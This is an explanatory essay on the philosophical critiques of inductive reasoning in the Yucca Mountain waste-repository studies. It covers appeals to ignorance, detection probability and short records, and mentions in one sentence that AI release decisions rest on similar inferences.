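# Philosophical critiques of inductive reasoning in the Yucca Mountain site studies, and their bearing on AI release decisions

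## What did the Yucca Mountain studies have to show, and who questioned their reasoning?

Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock on federal land in the Nevada desert, near Las Vegas. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *A Summary of Geologic Studies Through January 1, 1983* (1984), investigation of the mountain as a place to bury highly radioactive waste began in late 1977. The U.S. Department of Energy (DOE) later spent billions of dollars studying whether the rock could hold the waste, work called site characterization.

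The Yucca Mountain studies had to support a claim about the next 10,000 years. In the early 1990s the philosopher of science Kristin Shrader-Frechette, drawing on another philosopher and several geologists, argued that the evidence could not support such a claim, at least as the DOE's experts were using it. She objected less to particular measurements than to the inferences drawn from them. Such objections also apply to others who have to call something safe after a limited search for danger, because they make similar inferences. These now include the companies that decide whether an AI model is safe to release.

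### The waste, the rule and the rock

Macfarlane (2003), in *Underlying Yucca Mountain*, traces high-level waste to the wartime and Cold War plants that extracted plutonium for nuclear weapons from spent reactor fuel, a process called reprocessing, and left the residue in large tanks. Commercial power stations added their own spent fuel. Their operators had expected to send it away for reprocessing, but in 1974 India set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from its civilian program, President Carter later deferred American reprocessing indefinitely, and the fuel stayed in cooling pools beside the reactors. In the context of the repository, the NRC (the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear facilities) counts commercial spent fuel, the DOE's own spent fuel, and defense waste set in glass as high-level waste.

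Some of the waste will still be dangerous when the 10,000-year regulatory period ends. Plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years, the time in which half of any quantity decays, so about three quarters of it would remain after 10,000 years. The 10,000-year period comes from a standard proposed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and summarized in an appendix to the Code of Federal Regulations (2001). For 10,000 years after disposal, any release with more than one chance in 100 of occurring had to stay below a listed quantity. Less likely releases, down to one chance in 10,000, could be ten times as large. The EPA derived those quantities from a limit of 1,000 health effects over the whole period, for a repository holding the waste from 100,000 metric tons of reactor fuel.

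That explains the size of the permitted releases but not the length of the period. The EPA usually explained that 10,000 years is long enough to tell a good site from a poor one, and short enough for geologists to project what a site will do. The critics disputed that geologists could project that far. The standard was also stated in probabilities, so even an excellent description of the mountain could not show compliance. The DOE had to assign probabilities to events over a period longer than recorded history.

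The NRC added its own requirements. Waste packages had to contain the waste almost completely for 300 to 1,000 years. After that, the packages and the other engineered barriers could generally release no more than one part in 100,000 of each radioactive substance per year. Groundwater had to take at least 1,000 years to travel from the rock around the repository to the environment outside.

Water is what would most likely carry waste out of a repository, so the plan for Yucca Mountain relied mostly on keeping the waste away from it. Scientists had first considered burial below the water table, where water fills the pores of the rock, but they found that the water there moved fast, and the Geological Survey suggested burying the waste above the water table instead. Yucca Mountain has a deep water table and a dry climate. About 15 centimeters of rain fall in a year, and about 95 percent of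 that evaporates or goes into plants. Early estimates were that at most 4 millimeters a year would seep down to the repository, 300 meters below the surface. Minerals in the mountain's tuff, a rock made of solidified volcanic ash, would also catch some of the radioactive particles that did escape.

The site also had clear drawbacks. Macfarlane points out that the region has earthquakes, that young volcanic cones stand within sight of the ridge, and that the rock is chemically oxidizing, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends reducing conditions.

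### From nine sites to one

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the DOE responsible for studying and running disposal sites, the EPA for writing standards, and the NRC for licensing. The act provided for one repository in the west and another in the east. According to Stover (2011), in *The "scientization" of Yucca Mountain*, the DOE started with nine candidates, nominated five, and in 1986 recommended three for full study: Yucca Mountain, Deaf Smith County in Texas, and the Hanford nuclear reservation in Washington. That May, with midterm elections coming, President Reagan suspended the eastern search. In 1987 Congress amended the act so that the DOE would study only Yucca Mountain.

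Studying one site cost much less than studying three. It also suited powerful members of Congress. The Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington State, while Nevada had two junior senators. Once only Yucca Mountain was under study, a doubt about it threatened the whole program instead of being a reason to prefer another site. Stover quotes the journalist Gary Taubes, who thought that Congress had in effect sent the DOE to prove that the mountain would work.

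In 2002 the energy secretary formally found the site suitable, and the president and Congress overrode Nevada's objection. The DOE applied to the NRC for a license in 2008. After taking office, the Obama administration cut the program back and told the DOE to withdraw the application, and by early 2010 the White House was saying the site was no longer an option. Its press secretary said that science had decided the matter. But when a commission of experts asked the DOE for its reasons, the department cited Nevada's opposition and gave no scientific grounds. NRC staff still completed a technical evaluation in 2011 and a safety evaluation in 2015. The halt is therefore not evidence for or against the critics' arguments.

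The project has been stalled since. Homeland Security News Wire's *America's Nuclear Waste Impasse* reports that federal law still designates the site, but the licensing proceeding is suspended and there is no authorization to build and no opening date. In August 2026 Nevada's two senators reintroduced a bill to repeal the designation, which fits the White House's plans, according to Portuondo's *Nevada senators re-up Yucca Mountain repeal* (2026). As part of those plans, the DOE announced on December 1, 2026 that it was drafting agreements with Utah, Oklahoma and Tennessee for new nuclear campuses, which may include final disposal of used fuel, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Utah, Oklahoma, Tennessee chosen to host new nuclear campus* (2026). KPCW's *Utah named in top 3 states for nuclear campus* (2026) reports that Utah's application explicitly mentions a permanent repository,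 though Congress would have to approve a new disposal site first.

### How the guidelines defined a suitable site

In 1984 the DOE issued siting guidelines, Part 960 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, to break "suitable" down into questions that could be answered. The guidelines cover topics from groundwater and earthquakes to population and transport. Each topic has a qualifying condition that the site must satisfy. Many also have a disqualifying condition, which rules a site out whatever its other merits. The disqualifying condition for groundwater excludes a site where water is expected to reach the outside environment in under 1,000 years along a likely and significant path for the waste. The Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects later invoked this condition against Yucca Mountain in *State of Nevada and related findings* (1998).

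Appendix III of the guidelines defines four findings the DOE could make. Each has an unfavorable version that rules out the site. The favorable versions read as follows in the text in force until late 2001.

| Finding | Condition it concerns | What the favorable version requires of the evidence | Decision that called for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disqualifying | It "does not support a finding that the site is disqualified" | Nominating a site and recommending it for characterization |
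| 2 | Disqualifying | It "supports a finding that the site is not disqualified" at present, "and is not likely to be disqualified" | Selecting a site for a repository |
| 3 | Qualifying | It "does not support a finding that the site is not likely to meet" the condition | Nominating a site and recommending it for characterization |
| 4 | Qualifying | It "supports a finding that the site meets the qualifying condition" now, "and is likely to continue to meet" it | Selecting a site for a repository |

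Findings 1 and 3 are the lower-level findings, and 2 and 4 are the higher-level ones, though the appendix itself uses only the phrase "higher finding". The two levels differ in where the word "not" is placed. A higher-level finding requires evidence in favor of the site, while a lower-level finding requires only that the evidence not count against it. If nobody has ever studied a topic at a site, there is no evidence to support any finding, so the wording of findings 1 and 3, read strictly, is satisfied, and the wording of 2 and 4 is not.

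The wording of a lower-level finding suited its limited purpose. Such a finding allowed the Department of Energy (DOE) to nominate a site and recommend it for detailed study, but not to select it for a repository. It would be unreasonable to require proof that a site is good before allowing the work that might supply it. Another appendix to the guidelines lists the kinds of information the DOE should have at that early stage and acknowledges that the evidence will be imprecise. The DOE's environmental assessment used the findings this way, as grounds for nominating Yucca Mountain as one of five sites to characterize. The wording becomes a problem only if someone later treats a lower-level finding as a reason to believe that the site is safe.

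The *Early Site Suitability Evaluation* (1992), or ESSE, the document at the center of the dispute, applied these guidelines after the site's nomination and long before its selection. A team led by the contractor Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) wrote it for the DOE, mainly to discover early on whether anything about the mountain made it unsuitable. The team asked, for each guideline, whether information gathered since 1986 justified a new finding, and listed what the DOE would still have to learn before a final decision. Critics usually cite the report as Younker, Andrews and colleagues (1992), *Report of Early Site Suitability Evaluation of the Potential Repository Site*.

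The requirement of higher-level findings for selecting a site ended before the DOE selected one. As of June 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix III to Part 960* no longer contained finding 4 or the site-selection stage, and its only recorded amendment dates from November 2001, shortly before the 2002 recommendation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists a separate Part 963 with suitability guidelines for Yucca Mountain alone, so other criteria had replaced the requirement. But the rules for the decision no longer included, in its old form, the distinction the critics had cared about, between evidence that favors a site and a mere lack of evidence against it.

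### The critics

Shrader-Frechette was a philosophy professor at the University of South Florida with a degree in physics. Her 1992 article, *Risk Estimation and Expert Judgment*, identified four judgments that the DOE's risk studies relied on: that studies of a decade or less are enough to support predictions over 10,000 years, that models of the mountain's groundwater are reliable although nobody had confirmed them in the field, that the simplifications in those models do no harm, and that the samples from the site are numerous and typical enough to predict how it will behave. She thought the weak models and thin sampling called for more caution at Yucca Mountain but proved nothing against the site or against burial in general. She considered predicting so far ahead from such short studies so doubtful that it counted against permanently burying such waste anywhere, for the present.

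Shrader-Frechette's book *Burying Uncertainty* (1993) proposed keeping the waste in monitored, retrievable storage for about a century, in communities that had negotiated the terms, while scientists kept testing sites for permanent burial. She acknowledged that most governments and most scientific opinion were against her, and quoted a 1990 statement that deep burial had worldwide scientific consensus. According to the book's acknowledgments, the DOE and the state of Nevada supported her research on expert judgment in 1991 under a single grant. She was criticizing the DOE and Nevada was fighting it, so it is hard to infer bias in either direction from the funding.

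Richard Watson, a philosopher who wrote about reasoning in geology, argued in a 1982 paper on absence as evidence that the past absence of something does not show that it will be absent in the future, unless there is other evidence, such as a known process that would explain the absence. He published this five years before Congress settled on Yucca Mountain, and Shrader-Frechette applied it to the site studies. Naomi Oreskes, then a geologist at Dartmouth, said in unpublished remarks of March 1992 that extrapolating from short studies to long ones at the mountain "flies in the face of 300 years of geological practice."

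K. V. Hodges, a geologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raised his doubts from inside the DOE's own process, as one of 14 peer reviewers of the ESSE. The panel's consensus statement shared some of those doubts. His complaint was largely with Congress, which had asked geology for predictions when its strength is explaining the past. Hodges is closer to an independent witness than Watson, Oreskes and Shrader-Frechette, who are not independent of one another because Watson and Oreskes both read and criticized drafts of Shrader-Frechette's book.

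### What kind of reasoning they attacked

An argument is deductive if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. If the 8:10 bus runs every weekday and today is a weekday, then the bus runs today. An argument is inductive if its premises make the conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. Suppose a commuter has seen the bus leave at 8:10 on twenty mornings and expects it at 8:10 tomorrow. Even if all twenty observations are correct, the bus may still not come, because the road is closed. How likely it is to come depends on the number of observations and on how closely tomorrow resembles the days observed. The twenty mornings are therefore good evidence about the next morning but almost no evidence about the bus service a century from now.

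The case for Yucca Mountain had to be inductive, because observations made now do not entail what rock and water will do in 10,000 years. The DOE was therefore not at fault for reasoning inductively, and Shrader-Frechette did not claim it was. She accepted that science needs expert judgment, but objected that experts were overconfident in their judgments and often failed to say how far off those judgments might be. Her criticisms fall into three patterns.

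An appeal to ignorance takes a claim to be true because nobody has shown it to be false. Shrader-Frechette accused scientists of concluding that radioactive material would not migrate at a site because they knew of no way it could. Watson's principle about absence falls into this category, as does any use of a lower-level finding as proof of safety.

Another is extrapolating from short records to very long periods. Oreskes's remark was aimed at this, as was much of what Hodges wrote.

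The last pattern is that the studies presented opinion as objective probability. A measured frequency, such as the share of days on which a bus has run late, differs from a subjective probability, which is a number someone uses to express how strongly they believe something, but the two look the same on the page. Shrader-Frechette blamed the experts for hiding value judgments behind "a veneer of technical precision". The standard they had to meet was also partly to blame, because it set limits at one chance in 100 and one in 10,000, which left experts who had only an educated guess little choice but to state it as a number.

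## Does finding nothing wrong with a site show that it is suitable?

The DOE had to judge Yucca Mountain on several topics, including tectonics, the movement of the earth's crust that produces earthquakes and volcanoes. The site met the qualifying condition if future tectonic activity was not likely to release more radioactive material than the rules allowed. DOE assessors reported that "no mechanisms have been identified" through which the activity they expected could cause unacceptable releases. They therefore concluded that their evidence did not support a finding that the site was "not likely to meet" the condition.

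The assessors reasoned the same way about natural resources, which matter because people who have forgotten the repository might drill into it while looking for something valuable. They wrote that the site "has no known valuable natural resources" and again concluded that the evidence did not support an unfavorable finding. They drew the same conclusion about land ownership because they had identified no impediment to acquiring the land. At Hanford, then still a candidate, assessors wrote that the available data did not allow a final conclusion about radiation exposures before the repository closed, but they concluded that the evidence did not disqualify the site.

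Shrader-Frechette called all of these appeals to ignorance, and "from ignorance, nothing follows," she wrote.

### From "not shown unsuitable" to "likely suitable"

Read literally, the tectonics finding does not commit this fallacy, because its conclusion is about the evidence and makes no claim about the mountain. The argument that does commit it has one more step:

1. The assessors have identified no mechanism by which tectonic activity could cause unacceptable releases.
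2. So the evidence does not support a finding that the site is unlikely to meet the condition.
3. So the site is likely to meet the condition.

Step 2 more or less follows from step 1, since people who know of no way for something to happen usually have little evidence that it will. Step 3 needs the further premise that the assessors would probably have identified a mechanism if there were one. Whether that is true depends on how hard they looked, and where.

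The DOE's formal finding stopped at step 2, but the ESSE team went on to step 3. Younker and colleagues defined a lower-level suitability finding as "the negation of an unsuitability finding", which the evidence supports whenever it "does not indicate that the site is unsuitable". Yet their table of results gives the lower-level findings on tectonics, groundwater, geochemistry, climate and natural resources as "Condition is likely to be met". Under the definition, a topic that nobody had studied would qualify for a lower-level finding, and the table's wording would then imply that the site was likely to meet the condition.

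The team's members went beyond the definition by estimating how likely each condition was to be present and how much confidence a finding required, so "likely to be met" may have been an honest report of what they thought. But the rule for combining their views did not require a favorable estimate. If every member judged, at a minimum, that current information did not indicate an unsuitable site, the team recorded at least a lower-level finding. A member who did not know whether the site was suitable could truthfully agree to that, so ignorance counted toward suitability. A higher-level finding required unanimity, so one doubter could reduce it to a lower-level one.

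"Current information" could also mean a lot of evidence or very little. Younker and colleagues used the phrase for the material behind the 1986 environmental assessment and the later site characterization plan, and for anything that had appeared since, regardless of how much had been collected on a topic.

The DOE had also offered more support for its tectonics finding than Shrader-Frechette's quotation shows. As Younker and colleagues summarize the 1986 assessment, the DOE expected the largest nearby earthquake to have a magnitude of 6.8, on a fault about 14 kilometers west of the site, and it accepted that movement on smaller faults might rupture some waste containers. It thought the consequences would be small because so little water moved through the rock. By its calculations, releases would stay within the EPA's limits even if containment lasted only 300 years and the water flow was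 forty times its upper estimate of half a millimeter a year. So the DOE had identified a mechanism and argued that it was harmless. That argument depended on the estimate of the water flow, and Shrader-Frechette quotes site assessors who admitted that nobody had measured how much water was entering the mountain.

The inference about natural resources has two gaps. "No known" resources means that nobody has found any so far, which is evidence that there are none only if the surveys would have found them. "Valuable" means valuable now, but the people who might drill will live in an economy nobody can predict. According to Shrader-Frechette, DOE researchers had decided that deep tests for minerals and petroleum at the site were unnecessary, but still concluded that the potential for either was low. The ESSE's peer reviewers listed the future value of mineral deposits among the uncertainties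 that standard statistics could not quantify.

### The missing verdict

Shrader-Frechette blamed much of this on the choice of verdicts. Younker and colleagues wrote that current information could support a finding of either suitability or unsuitability, and allowed for no other outcome. She wanted a third verdict, such as "the data, at present, are inadequate to assess site suitability". She argued that scientists sort claims into refuted, confirmed and uncertain. A claim that has survived some tests remains uncertain, because a further test may refute it.

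Several of the ESSE's own reviewers also complained that they had only two choices, among them David Kreamer, a hydrologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas; Marco Einaudi, an economic geologist at Stanford; and Walter Arabasz of the University of Utah, who reviewed the work on earthquakes. One comment was that there was "not enough defensible, site-specific information available to warrant acceptance or rejection" of the site. Most of the reviewers still signed a statement that the report's conclusions on the guidelines were "balanced and defensible". In Shrader-Frechette's view, they did so because they were answering the question the DOE had asked them.

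Her best example of why a third verdict is needed comes from the waste. Engineers planned to set some of it in borosilicate glass, which hardly reacts with water, and for years one could reasonably have said that nobody knew of a way for the waste to escape the glass quickly. In 1992 scientists at Argonne National Laboratory dripped water onto a small glass cylinder containing neptunium, americium and plutonium, one drop a week. The slow dripping altered the glass so that it shed mineral flakes carrying the radioactive elements, and some of the flakes were too small to settle out of water. Nobody had known of this mechanism, so the list of known mechanisms had been a poor guide to how many there were. Glass may still be a good way to hold waste, depending on how much escapes and where it goes.

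Some of her other reasons are weaker. She argued that Bayesian decision theory, the standard mathematical account of choice with incomplete knowledge, has a separate category for outcomes so poorly known that nobody can assign them a probability. Many decision theorists do recognize such a category, but strict Bayesians deny that it exists. They hold that a person who knows very little should still state a probability and revise it as evidence comes in. Bayesian reasoning therefore does not require a verdict of "uncertain", though it also does not permit anyone to treat an unknown as a favorable result.

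The ESSE team answered that the siting guidelines "do not allow a 'no decision' finding", and that it had followed their intent. This is correct for lower-level findings, because the evidence either supports the conclusion that a site is unlikely to meet a condition or does not. For higher-level findings, the evidence may support neither the claim that the site meets a condition nor the claim that it doesn't. A topic in that position kept its lower-level finding, so the team did have a category for uncertain topics, which it labelled "suitable".

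| State of the evidence on a topic | Verdict under the ESSE's definitions | Verdict if "uncertain" were available |
|---|---|---|
| It indicates that the site fails the condition | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| Nobody has studied the topic | Suitable, lower level | Uncertain |
| Some of it favors the site and some does not | Suitable, lower level | Uncertain |
| It favors the site, but more information could change that | Suitable, lower level | Uncertain, leaning toward suitable |
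| It favors the site, and more information is unlikely to change that | Suitable, higher level | Suitable |

The scheme's main drawback is in the three middle rows, where a reader who sees a lower-level finding cannot tell a promising but unfinished study from no study.

Defenders of the DOE can reply that this hardly mattered, because a lower-level finding only allowed further study. That was true in 1986, but by 1992 the site was already under study. The lower-level findings then served as a progress report, and "suitable" was a poor heading for one. However, the team left formal findings to the DOE and drew as its main conclusion only that new information corroborated the site's suitability for characterization.

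### Who had to prove what

Shrader-Frechette also thought the rule unfair, because it required opponents to prove the site unsuitable but required no proof from supporters. She suggested the standard of a civil court, in which the side with the greater weight of evidence wins. This standard solves less than she supposed, because a civil court also has only two verdicts, and when the evidence is evenly balanced or missing, the party with the burden of proof loses. Someone would still have to decide which party that is. If the DOE, which wanted to bury the waste, had carried the burden, an unstudied topic would have counted against the site.

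On some questions the DOE did carry the burden of proof. The guidelines listed favorable conditions, which were early signs of a promising site, and potentially adverse ones. Younker and colleagues report that in 1986 the DOE declined to claim the favorable condition for tectonics, partly because it had no probabilities for most tectonic processes. It conceded the adverse condition that earthquakes near the site might become stronger or more frequent, because the available information could not rule this out. Despite having the same gaps in its knowledge, the DOE decided against the site on these points and in its favor on the qualifying condition, because the wording of each question determined the result when the answer was unknown. This counts against the idea that the assessors were only looking for favorable results, but it supports Shrader-Frechette's view that whoever writes the questions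 controls many of the answers.

Her complaint about time frames is weaker. For natural resources, the disqualifying condition covered only present-day activities and presently economic resources, while the qualifying condition also covered resources that might become valuable in the foreseeable future. She concluded that the DOE had made it easier to qualify the site than to disqualify it, because qualifying could rest on the present or the future and disqualifying only on the present. But a site has to satisfy the qualifying condition, and that is harder when the condition covers the future as well as the present, so a future resource could still rule out the site.

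She would be right if the team had treated the absence of a disqualifying condition as enough to make the site suitable, because a finding about the present would then have decided a question about the future. But the team kept the two questions separate. For natural resources, it made a higher-level finding on the disqualifying conditions and only a lower-level finding on the qualifying condition. One sentence in the ESSE can be read as treating that absence as enough, since it defines a suitability finding as the absence of a disqualifying condition "or" the presence of a qualifying one.

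### When a clean search is evidence

Someone who looks in the refrigerator and sees no milk has good reason to think there is none, because milk would be visible. Dissolved salt is invisible, so seeing no salt in a glass of water gives almost no reason to think the water is fresh.

Douglas Walton, a philosopher who studied everyday argument, built his account of the appeal to ignorance on this difference. *Arguments from Ignorance* (1996) gives the general form of such arguments: if a claim were true, we would know it; we do not know it; so, presumably, it is false. For example, a railway timetable that doesn't list a station is good evidence that the train does not stop there, because timetables list every stop. Walton held that the argument is often reasonable because of its first premise, that we would know if the claim were true. The DOE's findings usually lacked that premise.

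In *Absence as Evidence in Geology* (1982), Watson demands independent evidence, such as a known process that explains an absence, to justify projecting a past absence into the future. A kind of rock may have never dissolved only by chance, but if its minerals do not dissolve in the water that reaches it, there is reason to expect that it will not dissolve in the future, as long as the water stays the same.

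Despite her slogan, Shrader-Frechette allowed that it often makes practical sense to draw a conclusion when an exhaustive search for contrary evidence finds none. She objected that the Yucca Mountain studies were less representative and less comprehensive than they could reasonably have been. That objection concerns how good the search was, and it can be put into numbers.

Suppose a site either has a serious defect or does not. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that a search would find the defect if there is one. Let f be the false-alarm rate, the chance that the search would report a defect at a sound site. A defective site then gives a clean result with probability 1 − d, and a sound site gives one with probability 1 − f. By Bayes' theorem, which says how a probability should change with new evidence:

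P(defect, given a clean result) = (1 − d) × P(defect) / P(clean result)

P(no defect, given a clean result) = (1 − f) × P(no defect) / P(clean result)

Dividing one line by the other removes the chance of a clean result, which appears in both, and leaves a simple rule about odds:

odds of a defect after a clean search = odds before × (1 − d) / (1 − f)

Investigators can truthfully report that they found nothing wrong with a site whether their search was likely or unlikely to catch a defect, but the remaining chance of a defect differs greatly between the two cases. Suppose a site has an even chance of a defect, or odds of 1 to 1, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would catch a defect only one time in ten, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.9, and the chance of a defect falls from 50 percent to 0.9/1.9, or about 47 percent. If the search would catch a defect 95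 times in 100, a clean result multiplies the odds by 0.05, and the chance falls to about 5 percent.

| Detection probability (no false alarms) | Chance of a defect if it was 10% before | If it was 50% before | If it was 90% before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 47% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 5% | 31% |

Shrader-Frechette's slogan is right in the case shown in the top row, where nobody has searched and a clean record leaves every probability unchanged. The same is true whenever d equals f, because a clean result is then just as likely at a bad site as at a good one. Whenever d and f differ, a clean result changes the probability of a defect. If d is greater than f, it lowers that probability, though it may do so by very little.

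False alarms make a clean result less reassuring, because sound sites then come up clean less often. If half of all sound sites would set off an alarm, a clean result from a search with a detection probability of 0.95 leaves a 9 percent chance of a defect, compared with 5 percent if there were no false alarms.

The right-hand column of the table matters for Yucca Mountain because Shrader-Frechette thought the DOE had good reason to start out pessimistic. By her account, most American nuclear waste facilities had leaked, including the tanks at Hanford, which had lost more than 500,000 gallons of high-level waste. Someone who starts from a 90 percent chance of a serious defect needs a very good search to become even moderately confident in the site. Defenders of the site could fairly answer that leaks from steel tanks near the surface are weak evidence about a tunnel 300 meters down in dry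 rock. That supports a different starting figure, but it doesn't show how good the search was.

Repeating a weak search helps only if each repetition could catch what the others missed. If a site has a 50 percent chance of having a defect, and ten independent searches that each have a 0.1 probability of detecting it all find nothing, the chance of a defect falls to 26 percent. Ten runs of a computer model that leaves out fractures in the rock count as one search with a detection probability of zero for any danger that comes through fractures.

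A site can also fail in many ways, and a search may detect some of them well and miss others. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the chance of failure comes from events nobody examined, and that the search would catch nine out of ten problems in the other half. The search would then have a 45 percent chance of detecting a defect. If the site was as likely as not to have a defect before the search, a clean result lowers that chance to about 35 percent, and more than nine tenths of the remaining chance comes from the events nobody examined.

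The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford reach the same formula in *The Rationality of Informal Argumentation* (2007), using the terms of medical testing, in which d is a test's sensitivity and 1 − f its specificity. They use it to explain why only some appeals to ignorance sound absurd. The argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved otherwise is weak, since nobody has a test that would reveal their absence. The argument that a drug is safe because trials have found no toxic effects can be strong. In an experiment Hahn and Oaksford published in 2004, people found short arguments of this kind about a drug's effects more convincing when there had been many tests rather than one, and when they already leaned toward the conclusion. Both results are consistent with the formula. The experiment shows that ordinary judgment roughly follows the rule, but not that people can accurately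 estimate the probability of detecting a problem in a mountain.

The hardest number to justify is the probability of a defect before the search. In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), the philosopher of science Elliott Sober does without it. He compares how probable the observation is under each hypothesis and counts it as evidence for the one that makes it more probable. If there are no false alarms, a clean search favors a sound site over a defective one by 20 to 1 when the detection probability is 0.95, but by only 1.1 to 1 when it is 0.1. Sober also borrows the physicist Arthur Eddington's example of a fisherman whose net has a mesh too wide to catch small fish. His catch would look the same whether or not the lake was full of them.

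Sober's approach still needs a detection probability, which is difficult to estimate for a repository. Radiologists can measure how often they detect an illness by reading scans of patients whose illness other doctors have confirmed, but nobody has a set of repositories that failed after 5,000 years to test a site study against. Nor can anyone measure how likely a search was to find a mechanism that no one had thought of, such as the one that flaked the glass at Argonne. The formula is useful even so, because it shows that anyone who argues from a search that found nothing has to defend an estimate of the detection probability.

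### What the ESSE team had searched

The ESSE's findings vary a great deal by this test, and the level of a finding is only a rough guide to the search behind it. Some findings required no inference from absence. Younker and colleagues gave a higher-level finding on population partly because the nearest highly populated area is about 85 miles from the site. A search is unlikely to miss a city. The disqualifying condition on erosion concerned whether the repository could lie at least 200 meters down, which could be determined by measurement.

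On dissolution, the possibility that the rock might dissolve and open a path for waste, the team did argue from absence, and argued well. Mineral studies showed that quartz, cristobalite and feldspar make up more than 98 percent of the volcanic rock. Neither these minerals nor the silicates and oxides that make up the rest dissolve in the kind of groundwater found there. Geologists had looked for signs of past dissolution in the volcanic rock and found none, and further mineral studies after 1986 found none either. A deep borehole just east of the site did reach carbonate rock, which can dissolve, but the team did not expect waste to travel through it, because a layer that blocks water lies in between and the pressure would push water upward, away from the carbonate. Watson asked for this kind of argument, in which the search could have found the problem and there is a known reason for its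 absence.

Tectonics is a mixed case. Because the team had identified no credible scenario in which fault movement or shaking could "directly cause loss of waste isolation", it supported a higher-level finding that the site was not disqualified. But researchers had actually looked for problems. Despite intensive study, geologists had found no fault movement from roughly the last two million years in places without older movement, which suggests that new faults seldom appear in unbroken rock. To see how tunnels withstand shaking, researchers at the neighboring Nevada Test Site, where the government tested nuclear weapons, had placed instruments in a tunnel about half a kilometer from an underground explosion. The explosion registered magnitude 5.0 and shook the ground at up to 27.6 times the acceleration of gravity, but it did only minor damage to the tunnel.

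But that study was the only one since 1986 that the team could find on what happens to the waste packages and other engineered barriers after an earthquake. An undamaged tunnel is some evidence about the effects of shaking, but very little about what happens when a fault cuts through a container. The team also noted that new field data since 1986 had come mainly from continued monitoring. So the statement that "no credible scenarios were identified" partly reflects how little anyone had examined.

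Boulders sit precariously on the steep slopes of Yucca Mountain, with an undisturbed coating of desert varnish, a dark film that builds up very slowly on exposed rock. Younker and colleagues reasoned that the boulders had apparently not turned for hundreds of thousands of years, and so that shaking close to the acceleration of gravity had not occurred in that time. If strong shaking reliably topples such boulders, their survival is strong evidence that none occurred, over a period far longer than any instrument's record. But the team added that nobody had calibrated the observation by comparing fallen boulders with measured shaking in real earthquakes. Better evidence would require that comparison, because without it the probability that strong shaking would topple a balanced boulder was a guess.

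The team was just as candid about the limits of computer simulations of whether an earthquake could push the water table up toward the waste. The simulations and past earthquakes indicated rises of no more than a few meters, far short of the repository. The team cautioned that the simulations might not have covered the actual range of geological conditions and did not include the wetter rock that a future climate might bring. These cautions are about detection probability, although the team did not use the term. They are more informative than the finding itself because they show what it left untested.

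The search for problems was weakest for events that could disrupt the repository as a whole. According to Shrader-Frechette, the ESSE team acknowledged that it had not quantitatively evaluated faulting or human intrusion in its performance analyses. It relied instead on other assessments that had "uncovered no information" indicating a likely disqualification. Yet the consultants Golder Associates had found in a 1990 study that the site might violate the EPA's standards only if disruptive events released waste directly to the environment. The team had therefore searched most thoroughly under conditions in which Golder expected no violation.

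In other cases, assessors hardly looked for problems. One group predicted that the repository would cause less than one health effect every 1,400 years, after acknowledging that they had not considered flow through fractures, which could carry waste quickly. When John Bell, the reviewer for radiological safety, asked how the ESSE team had determined that no significant amount of radioactive material would be released, the team replied that the model and calculations for the site were "yet to be completed".

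The finding on land ownership was different because any obstacle would be political and lie in the future, so no study of the site could have detected it. Younker and colleagues gave the finding a higher level because a legal process existed for withdrawing the land from other uses and they anticipated "no unusual impediments", but the DOE never obtained the rights it needed.

The team handled absence of evidence most carefully when it assessed groundwater. The evidence did not rule out a few fast paths through the rock along which water might travel in less than 1,000 years. The team saw that not having found such a path was weak evidence that there was none, so it gave only a lower-level finding on the disqualifying condition. In its table, the team then reported that the condition was "not likely to be present".

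### When a model agrees with the data

Finding nothing wrong with a site does not prove that it is sound. The argument that it does has a form logicians call affirming the consequent: if a site is sound, investigators will find nothing wrong with it; they find nothing wrong; so the site is sound. This form is invalid because something else may explain the observation. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), by Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and the hydrologist Kenneth Belitz, applies the point to computer models. Its example is a person who promises to stay home and work if it rains. A friend who finds the person at home cannot conclude that it is raining, because there are other reasons to stay in. Similarly, a groundwater model may reproduce measured water levels because it is right, because two of its errors cancel out, or because someone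 adjusted it until it fitted. The DOE spoke of "verifying" and "validating" its models. By verification it meant little more than checking that a program calculates correctly, often by comparing the results with a known solution. Oreskes and her coauthors objected that both words suggest established truth, which no model of an open natural system can have, since some of what affects the system always lies outside the model. They preferred to call a model "confirmed" to some degree.

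A match between a model and the data is weaker evidence for the model if rival models would have matched as well, just as a clean search is weaker evidence for a site if a defective site would also have come out clean. Younker and colleagues give an example when they discuss how the faults around Yucca Mountain formed. In one model, the upper crust slides along a shallow, gently sloping fault. In another, steep faults reach down about 15 kilometers, and in a third, much of the movement is sideways, along separate segments. The team found no unambiguous evidence to distinguish among the three. All three fit what geologists had observed, so the fit gave no reason to prefer one of them, although it did count against any model that could not explain the same observations. The team therefore treated all three as plausible, alone or in combination, when evaluating the site, and stayed open to others.

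## Can records of a few decades support a claim about ten thousand years?

Someone who watches a fault for a year will probably see nothing whether it moves once in a thousand years or never, so a year without movement is almost no evidence about the next ten thousand years. Shrader-Frechette thought that observing for too short a time was the most serious weakness of the Yucca Mountain studies, and her 1992 article lists the records she thought were too short.

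Scientists had about 30 years of rainfall data from the neighboring Nevada Test Site, and both the amount of rain and its variability appeared to be rising. Laboratory records were shorter. Typical experiments ran for 6, 11 or 18 months, and some tests of how radioactive material moves ran for only 2 months. Tests of spent fuel and canister metal ran for three years or a little more. Project scientists used the label "long-term" for both a 304-day experiment on slices of tuff in hot groundwater and a nine-year field study of material spreading from an underground nuclear explosion. The 304-day experiment was long compared with a laboratory test of a few weeks, but the regulatory period of 10,000 years is about 12,000 times as long as that experiment.

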